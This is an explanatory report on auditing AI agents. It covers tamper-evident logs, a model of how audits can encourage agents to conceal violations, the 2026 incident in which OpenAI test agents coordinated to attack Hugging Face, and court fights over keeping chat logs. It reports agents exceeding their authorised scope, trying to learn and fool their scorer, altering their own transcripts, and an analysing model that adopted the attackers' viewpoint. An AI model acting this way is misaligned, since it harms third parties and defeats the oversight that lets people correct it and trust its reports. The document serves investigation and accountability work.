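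Hiring an auditor does not solve the problem if the auditor reads the same log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a case similar to the wholesaler's, in which an operator alters an invoice system's log of exceptions after the event. In one arrangement, the company's internal audit team has a second agent recheck the invoices using the provider's logs. The alteration remains undetectable because an operator with access to the machine can rewrite those logs. In another, an outside firm uses a log with cryptographic proofs attached, and any rewrite breaks one of the proofs.

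### Chaining the entries together

These proofs rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits for a single word or a month of traces. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a very different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

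A hash chain links each log entry to all the entries before it. When the software writes entry *i*, it combines the new entry with the previous fingerprint and calculates

h(*i*) = H(h(*i*−1), entry *i*)

where H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent changed the bank details of three suppliers that Tuesday. For each change, the log records the staff number of the clerk who approved it, or 0 if nobody did. SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the staff number, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1. The second entry is for the packaging company, and somebody later changes its 0 to 214 to make it look as if a clerk had approved the new account.

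| Entry | Original staff number | Original fingerprint | Staff number after the edit | Fingerprint recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 221 | 214 | 221 |
| 2 | 0 | 547 | 214 | 761 |
| 3 | 305 | 134 | 305 | 632 |

The original fingerprint of entry 2 comes from 7 × 221 + 0 = 1,547, which leaves 547. An auditor who repeats the calculation on the edited entry gets 761, which does not match the stored 547. Replacing the stored 547 with 761 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose fingerprint, 134, depends on 547. Deleting entry 2 would also create a mismatch, because entry 3 would then produce 852 instead of 134.

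The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so about one random edit in a thousand would go unnoticed, and someone could also work out an edit that keeps the fingerprint the same. SHA-256 has roughly 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has a practical way to work out such an edit.

### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

A chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single entry. If the packaging company wants to check the entry about its own account and knows only the chain's last fingerprint, it has to recalculate every step from that entry to the end. To do that, it needs all the later entries, including other suppliers' details.

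A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For a log of four entries, the software works as follows:

1. It calculates a fingerprint for each entry: A, B, C and D.
2. It combines them in pairs: E = H(A, B) and F = H(C, D).
3. It combines those two into a single fingerprint for the whole log, called the root: R = H(E, F).

Suppose the packaging company already has R from a source it trusts. To check entry 2, it asks the wholesaler for that entry and the fingerprints A and F, but receives none of the other entries. It calculates B from entry 2, then E from A and B, then R from E and F. If the result matches the R it already had, entry 2 is in the log exactly as written.

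Each time the log doubles in size, this check needs only one more fingerprint. A log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. The software needs to mix a random value into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise a supplier could hash every staff number until one matched A, and learn who had approved a competitor's account.

Cryptographers call this an inclusion proof. A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without any change to its older entries. If the wholesaler's log grows from four entries to eight, its new root is H(R, G), where G is the combined fingerprint of the four new entries. Anyone who kept R can ask for G and repeat the calculation. If somebody has altered one of the first four entries, R will no longer produce the new root.

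A Merkle tree also makes it easier to delete personal information. The wholesaler can erase an entry's text but keep its fingerprint, so outsiders can still check the rest of the log.

### What a fingerprint cannot prove

Neither structure protects a log from someone who controls all of it. That person can edit an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, producing the log in the right-hand columns of the table, where all the fingerprints are consistent with one another. Only someone who had kept a note of the original final value, 134, could tell that the log should not end in 632.

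The company therefore has to lodge its latest fingerprint with someone it does not control, such as an insurer or an outside auditor. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so lodging one an hour takes only about 280 kilobytes a year, and a fingerprint of a long log reveals nothing useful about its contents. The timing matters more than the storage, because an administrator can change a new entry without detection until the next fingerprint is lodged, which could be up to an hour on an hourly schedule or a month on a monthly one.

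A chain also protects false entries, such as an approval that faulty software recorded for clerk 214 when nobody had approved the payment. The published copy of Bloom's sanctions order has a similar limit. The US Government Publishing Office attached a statement, dated 19 December 2025, that nobody has altered the document since the office released it. Bloom had signed the order eight months earlier, and the statement does not cover that period. It is also not evidence of whether Tesla described its search accurately.

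If the software never logged a payment, the chain of fingerprints is still valid. To find the gap, an investigator needs a record from another source, such as the bank's list of payments. If the bank lists 41 payments and the agent's log contains 40, the log is missing one.

Finally, a fingerprint can help verify a file but cannot restore it. Suppose McGee's car had sent an independent registry the snapshot's fingerprint and Tesla's confirmation that it had received the file. The plaintiffs could have disproved Tesla's conclusion in 2023, and the court could have checked that the hacker's copy was unaltered. They would still have needed a copy of the snapshot. The confirmation message on the chip eventually served a similar purpose, but only because the Highway Patrol had kept parts of the wrecked car for more than five years.

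### How audits can encourage concealment

Somebody also has to check the records, and checking every run costs money. Economists have long argued that rare inspections can deter wrongdoing if the penalty is heavy enough. Gans and Holden ask whether that holds for AI agents that can hide what they did and alter the evidence.

In one model of AI auditing, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how thoroughly to conceal the unauthorised one. The company that provides the agent sets the odds of an audit and the penalty. It has more freedom in setting the penalty than an employer has with staff, because it writes the objective that the agent is trained to pursue.

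More frequent audits deter some violations, but the agents that still break the rules conceal more, so the auditor may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a company raises its audits from 10% of runs to 20%. If the remaining violators respond by hiding more, so that evidence survives in 40% of cases instead of 90%, the share caught falls from 9% to 8%. Fewer detections could mean that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding more, and the company cannot tell which from the count alone.

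Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can still deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, agents must not be able to learn in advance which checks they will face, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can discover the checks in advance, the company cannot make up for very rare audits by raising the penalty.

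Only the condition about evidence depends on how the company keeps its records. Suppose a violation earns an agent 10 points, the penalty is 1,000 points and the company audits 2% of runs. The expected penalty is 20 points, which is more than the agent gains. But if the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 3 points, it gains 7 points overall, even if the company audits every run or multiplies the penalty by a hundred. To prevent this, the company would have to keep records that the agent cannot erase, make concealment harder, or reduce the gain from the violation, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping when it cannot finish a task legitimately.

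A fingerprint of the log stored elsewhere can help even when it does not prevent erasure, because the broken chain is evidence that something happened. The company can then penalise the break as well as the original violation. The fingerprint does not help if the agent can keep an action out of the log.

Gans and Holden assume in their model that agents understand the rules and weigh penalties against gains, but they acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its options. They apply the model to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, where the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. In their analysis, the deterrent failed instead because the worst penalty the agents expected was losing credit for the task, and because OpenAI had decided in advance how its grader would work, which gave the agents a reason to find out.

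## What could be reconstructed from the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 then joined an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.

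Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies worked out who was responsible. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and saved copies while removing the originals from public view. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. If OpenAI had deleted the files without copying them, it would have lost the credentials, which were one of the two links between its agents and the intrusion.

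### The surviving records

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August.

OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, with the raw chain of thought instead of the summaries that customers usually get. It also provided a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had split most of the files into hundreds or thousands of fragments, so the copy contained 1.2 million entries.

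Because the investigators had both the board's messages and the transcripts, they could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and found it for 93. This is like checking the wholesaler's bank statement against its agent's log. From this and other evidence, they concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

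In an earlier version of the same check, based on the first two visits, the investigators could find who wrote only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. They had only about 285 transcripts then, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. This time it used a much simpler rule, selecting any agent in the tests whose transcript mentioned the board.

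The fuller set of transcripts changed the investigators' account of events as well as adding detail. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had altered some of their own records. They also learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. A search for known signs of an intrusion tends to return the transcripts that fit what the company already suspects.

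### What the reasoning revealed

Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At the time, the accepted explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Someone who saw only the actions would probably agree, since the agents searched private datasets for material about benchmarks.

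The transcripts show that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they assumed in their reasoning that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have passed by just handing in their answers. Hugging Face's server logs would not have shown this mistaken assumption, which drove much of the attack.

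The investigators had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
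| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Even many errors would not eliminate the gap between 97 and 21, but they might eliminate the gap between 97 and 89. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, so the theft explanation was partly right but incomplete.

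The reasoning is also evidence of what the agents "knew", in the limited sense that they wrote it down before acting. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This would correspond to the knowing violation in the invoice case, so an investigator would look at how OpenAI trained the model before blaming whoever wrote the instructions.

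One agent decided that the activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. Since the email was never sent, the plan would have left no trace at Hugging Face or anywhere else outside OpenAI.

Chains of thought can leave out real influences, so these explanations may be incomplete, but an explicit admission is still good evidence. The investigators' negative findings are weaker because they depend on a search having missed nothing important. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. They also found little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to hiding from automated checks.

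A search of incomplete transcripts can rule out a common behaviour far more confidently than a rare one. If the transcripts cover 90% of what happened, and a search spots an assumed 80% of the cases in them, the chance of finding any particular event is 72%. If a single agent had tried to warn somebody, the investigators would have had a 28% chance of missing it. If three had tried independently, the chance of missing all three would have been about 2%. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also cautioned that the account might be incomplete.

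The public can check less of this than the investigators could. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI cited its intellectual property to limit the published version to only 30 of them, and the investigators paraphrased others.

### Missing times and missing minutes

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the time and computing power available. Their absence made it hard to work out which agent had made a discovery and which had copied it.

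The investigators improvised a way to estimate when each step happened. Agents sometimes learned the time by accident, for instance by running a command that printed the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. Suppose an agent learned the time at 14:00 and again at 15:00, with 21 steps in between. The method would put the end of the fifth step at 14:14. But if the third step took 40 minutes and each of the others took one, the fifth step really ended at 14:44.

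Errors that large were rare where fixed points were close together. When the investigators hid known times and estimated each one from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test could only use places where the agent had seen a clock, and these tended to cluster, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. A time stamp on every action would have added a few bytes to each entry and made estimating the times unnecessary.

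Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Each agent worked inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment, which sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages under its own name and noted that it did not remember sending them. Other transcripts ended before the agent's activity did. In one case, a script the agent had left running posted a message about three and a half hours after the transcript ended.

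About 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations that the agents themselves had made.

The investigators could not fully verify the message board either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it by 19 July. The investigators found agents that had tried to edit or delete messages, but none that had succeeded, and thought it unlikely that anybody had materially changed the board. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against. If OpenAI had regularly stored hashes of the board outside that system, for example in a hash chain, the investigators could have tested whether older messages had changed.

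Some evidence losses came from the response to the incident. OpenAI reimaged the machines it knew the agents had compromised, replacing everything on their disks with a clean copy. Reimaging removes an intruder's tools, but it also destroys any evidence on the disk unless somebody copies the disk first. OpenAI had been more careful two weeks earlier, when agents compromised the package server before the Hugging Face attack. It took that server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. It started a fresh server on 6 July, which cleared the agents' earlier messages from the live system. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that change. If the preserved storage includes those messages, somebody could still read them.

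### The questions nobody outside could ask

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose these dates because agents first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The period is sensible for a study of the Hugging Face attack, but it excludes the first message boards, which agents built during training in May, and the agents' spread through OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

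The agreement also listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

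This is a serious gap for an accountability inquiry because it leaves out what people at OpenAI knew and decided, and the only account of that comes from the company. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance in early July, and the company resumed cyber tests on 7 July. It acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. An outside investigator would want to see the alert, the advice and the names of those who received them.

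### An investigator that took part in the attack

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At an average of five million each, a person reading without a break would need nearly 40 years to finish them. A model could read them once in about 16 minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed. The investigators therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits.

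The analysing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the agent analysing this failed to make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

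The choice of model made matters worse, since GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said that the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. The quoted passages are safer to rely on than the totals, because a person could look up a passage in the transcript but would have to repeat the search to check a count. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the search. Ordinary errors would have remained, but two unrelated models are less likely to favor the same agents.

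### Running the model again

To find the cause of an agent's behavior, an investigator often needs to know what the agent would have done if one circumstance had been different. A transcript shows only what the agent did and wrote in July, so the investigator has to replay the run. The table lists what a replay requires.

| What replay needs | Why it matters | Position after the July attack |
|---|---|---|
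| The exact model version | Further training can change how a model behaves | OpenAI had locked the main model away |
| The settings | Randomness, running time and safeguards all affect the result | OpenAI had run the tests with reduced safeguards, and agents had different budgets |
| The prompts | A small change of wording can alter a decision | The investigators could read the task instructions |
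| The tool results | An agent acts on what its tools return | The transcripts held most of them, apart from the lost and altered parts |
| The environment | Servers, websites and other agents all shaped events | OpenAI had begun rebuilding its systems, and Hugging Face had shut the agents out |

Even with everything in the table, a second run may differ from the first because the software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the language model assigns. An investigator can record the random seed and reuse it, or set the software to always pick the most likely token.

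The arithmetic can still vary, because computers round their results and the order of a sum can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up millions of numbers, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the machine is handling.

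Usually the difference is too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. If this happened on average once in every 100,000 tokens, a run of 100,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of coming out the same. For a run of a million tokens, the chance would be about one in 22,000. With hundreds of agents answering one another's messages, a one-second delay could also change the order in which they read them.

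Replay is therefore better at measuring how often a model does something than at reproducing a single event. An investigator could load a transcript up to the point where an agent first read about the stolen credentials, have the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it joined the attack. Repeating the test without the other agents' messages would show how much those messages affected the result. Testing a single decision like this may require only the saved text and the model, without recreating Hugging Face's servers or the 1,200 other agents.

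This method would have suited one of OpenAI's seven questions. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. The investigators concluded from the transcripts that impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. They could have tested this by giving the same model 100 impossible tasks and 100 solvable ones. If it looked for a way to cheat in 60 of the impossible tasks and 55 of the solvable ones, the impossible tasks would explain little, and the investigators would have more reason to suspect the model's training.

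The investigators could not run the test on the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent. After the incident, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it had been trained differently, so its behaviour would have been a poor guide to the research model's.

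OpenAI had an obvious reason to lock the model away, since its agents had broken into another company and into OpenAI's own systems. It moved the model to restricted storage instead of permanently deleting it, so supervised tests in a sealed environment may still be possible later. But until somebody agrees to unlock it, an encrypted model is as useless to investigators as a deleted one. A model can also become unavailable without any emergency. If the wholesaler's provider withdraws an old model to free its computers for a new one, the vendor can no longer test whether the white text in the email caused the payment, even if it has kept the whole trace.

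METR had asked for this kind of access in late July, as the investigation was being arranged. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to have access to run every model involved in a serious incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asked for complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. For the deepest inquiries, it suggested retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepted that all this could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, a nearly complete set of transcripts for the agreed period.

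### Working from public traces

In early September, a different group of investigators had to work without any of OpenAI's files. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found more sites. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* described some as wikis two decades old and others as text-storage services. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers thought these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because this group had permission to use the web and had not needed to escape a sandbox.

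Wiki software normally saves the time of every edit and the earlier versions of the page, so volunteers could hope to get from old wikis the exact times that METR and Redwood had to estimate. But a wiki page lacks the reasoning behind the edit, the instructions the agent was following, and firm proof of who was running it.

Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates security incidents, also could not recover a mailbox set to expire after 48 hours or a file on a service that kept uploads for 12 hours, because both had already been deleted. If outsiders take 60 days on average to discover such activity, and delays follow the pattern assumed earlier for AI logs, a 48-hour window would preserve about 3% of the evidence and a 12-hour window less than 1%. These services delete data quickly because their users want them to, and their operators had no reason to expect that investigators would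 need the contents.

Asymmetric Security said judging intent would require the full transcripts. The Hugging Face case supports this. From the outside, an agent that posts an answer to a wiki might be following an instruction to share its work, copying other agents, or deliberately evading a rule. METR and Redwood could tell such cases apart because they had the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI could provide.

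### OpenAI's search of its own records

OpenAI also looked for other incidents in a retrospective review of about 50 petabytes of its data, and found the Medicare breach. In September the company told Reuters that it had not yet found anything else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

A search on that scale cannot be as thorough as METR and Redwood's. At five million tokens each and about four bytes a token, their 1,300 transcripts would come to roughly 26 gigabytes of text. Fifty petabytes is about two million times as much, and analysing all of it at the same rate per gigabyte would cost around $770 billion. Nobody would need to spend nearly that much, because much of OpenAI's data is probably not text and a first pass can be far cheaper than a full analysis. But any affordable search has to begin with filters, which can miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

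OpenAI's statement is therefore decent evidence that there was no second attack as large and conspicuous as the one on Hugging Face, but weaker evidence about smaller incidents. Outsiders cannot check either claim without knowing what the company searched for, what the filters rejected and how the company judged severity.

### Whether the inquiry was independent enough

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and call the three investigators some of the most respected people in their field. But Jackson and Ford object that three people had six days to examine an incident of this size, under limits set by OpenAI and with a model that had taken part in it. The company under investigation chose both the investigators and what they could see. Jackson and Ford accept that there may have been legitimate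 reasons for the limits, but argue that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations but view the exercise more positively, calling it an "excellent precedent". They describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts during an unusually busy period, made staff available for questions and invited the investigators back twice. The investigators took no payment apart from the free credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

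The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They write that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. An official investigator such as the NTSB would feel less of this pressure, because its access does not depend on a carmaker inviting it back.

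The praise and the criticism can be reconciled, because defenders compare the inquiry with a company investigating itself in private, while critics compare it with a public investigation that has legal powers. The inquiry did well on the first comparison, since it corrected the accepted explanation of the motive for the attack and published its own error rates. The second comparison is more relevant to accountability, and Cotra, who helped write the report, has said that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer their data.

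The investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill for transcripts. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of records, but said they would publish without them if they could state the limitation. OpenAI chose publication without the records because collecting them would take substantial extra time. Nine days later, after confirming that the existing transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, it offered a fuller set. If it had not, the investigators could not have compelled it to, and their report would not have mentioned that agents had altered their own records.

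## Arguments for and against keeping agent traces

OpenAI could offer the fuller set of transcripts in August because it had not deleted them. It does not follow that every company should keep every trace, since most runs harm nobody and many traces contain other people's private information. The case for keeping them starts from three premises:

1. People notice some failures only weeks or months later.
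2. The outcome of a failure seldom shows its cause.
3. Nobody knows in advance which run an investigator will need.

A company that waits for a reason to save a trace will often be too late, so it should save traces by default and delete them on a schedule.

The 2026 incidents support the first two premises. The false tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for ten weeks, and the agents' actions at Hugging Face suggested the wrong main motive. The third premise is true of individual runs but less true of kinds of agent. A company cannot predict which payment will go wrong, but it knows which of its agents can make payments. An agent's assigned task is a poorer guide to risk than its abilities. The agent in Philadelphia was only supposed to invent and test example tasks, but it could submit forms on real websites. The argument therefore works best for agents that can spend money or change other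 people's systems, whatever their assigned task.

Keeping a random 1% of traces would be a cheaper default. It would have saved the traces of about 12 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board in July, probably enough to reveal that the agents were cooperating. But the wholesaler would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of having the trace of its £18,400 payment.

### Privacy and the order to keep deleted chats

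The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). Keeping agent traces by default is hard to reconcile with either principle, because a company that says it cannot know which run will matter is close to admitting that it has no use for most of the data.

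The GDPR does not rule out keeping traces, though. A company can refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for legal claims, and security is a legitimate purpose for holding data. A company that has measured how long it takes to discover its failures can justify keeping traces for about that long. It would struggle to justify keeping everything indefinitely, but the three premises don't require that.

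Courts can override a company's deletion schedule, as one did in a New York copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was erasing chats within 30 days if users deleted them or had marked them as temporary. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, declined to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to start preserving all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

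According to OpenAI, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the preservation order made it break its promises to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom use ChatGPT to write wedding vows or learn about a relative's illness. It already kept tens of billions of chats, which it considered more than enough for a statistical sample. It calculated from the newspapers' own account that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also said that full compliance would take months of engineering, and that API customers' logs were irrelevant because those customers could not choose which logs to delete.

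The main disagreement was over whether deleted chats differed from the rest. Wang worried that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall would be more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI answered that nobody had produced evidence of this. Wang refused to reconsider, and on 26 June Sidney Stein, the district judge, called the idea a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

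If Wang was right, a larger sample of the surviving chats would not have solved the problem. Suppose users deleted a tenth of all chats, and 60 per million of the deleted chats reproduced an article, the most that OpenAI's figure allows. If the rate among the surviving chats was 20 per million, the true overall rate would be 24 per million (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20). A sample of surviving chats would give a rate of about 20 per million, whether it contained 20 million chats or two billion.

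OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the GDPR or similar laws apply. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the newspapers had identified. OpenAI complained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the Times still wanted it to keep data from April to September 2025.

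### The fight over 20 million chats

Meanwhile, the parties argued about how many chats the newspapers could see. The newspapers first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In a later court filing, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say they asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

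Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people who wrote the chats, and doubted that anonymisation would protect them. The doubt is reasonable, since someone who describes a rare illness and a small town may be recognisable without a name. Stein nevertheless upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. He considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the limits on who could see the chats sufficient protection.

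By then, OpenAI had delivered the chats with 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per chat by Wang's estimate. She called this "frankly mindboggling", according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (2026), and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

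In July the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of chats after the Times sued. They also say it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because it kept deleting them while Wang's order was in force. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. In August it accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

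The newspapers needed to know how often something happened, so a sample could serve their purpose, but someone investigating a bad payment needs the trace of one particular run. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats, a random sample of 20 million would have a one in 1,000 chance of including any given chat. An incident investigator has no reason, however, to read millions of strangers' conversations. A company can keep many traces and let people read very few, which answers much of the privacy objection if the company can enforce the restriction.

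Deletion can also hurt the person whose data is deleted. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking in Australia. The only public evidence was screenshots taken by the person who deployed the agent. Australian privacy law gave the stranger a right to see any personal information the gym held, but did not require the gym to keep a record of the cancellation.

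### Traces as a target for thieves

Agents handle passwords, customer records and unpublished source code, and their traces can contain all of these. A store of traces is therefore worth stealing even if every agent behaved perfectly.

METR (2026) describes a near miss from May of that year. Its public website for reading traces from its tests also accepted database queries, and a bug would have let a visitor reach unpublished evaluation data. METR tries to keep output from private models, and any hidden chain of thought, behind stricter barriers than ordinary test results, but some of this more sensitive data had ended up in the database by accident. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. Hackers attacking METR around that time had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the bug or obtained any private data.

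METR had sorted its traces by sensitivity, but a filing mistake defeated this sensible precaution. It responded in part by logging more, including database queries and API use. A company that keeps fewer logs has less for thieves to take, but it will find it harder to tell whether they took anything.

Developers can make a stolen trace less useful to a thief. An investigator may need to know which password an agent used, but rarely needs the password itself, so the software can replace it with a label before writing the entry. Short-lived passwords also help, since most of those in an old trace will no longer work. Medical details and trade secrets are harder to protect because they stay sensitive for years, and an investigator may need to read them. A shorter retention window limits how much of this material a thief can copy. At a steady volume of work, a 180-day store holds six times as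 many traces as a 30-day store.

### Cheap to store, expensive to read

At about four bytes a token, a trace of ten million tokens takes up roughly 40 megabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the trace for six months costs about half a cent. A company that produced a thousand such traces a day and kept each for 180 days would be storing 7.2 terabytes, which would cost about $144 a month.

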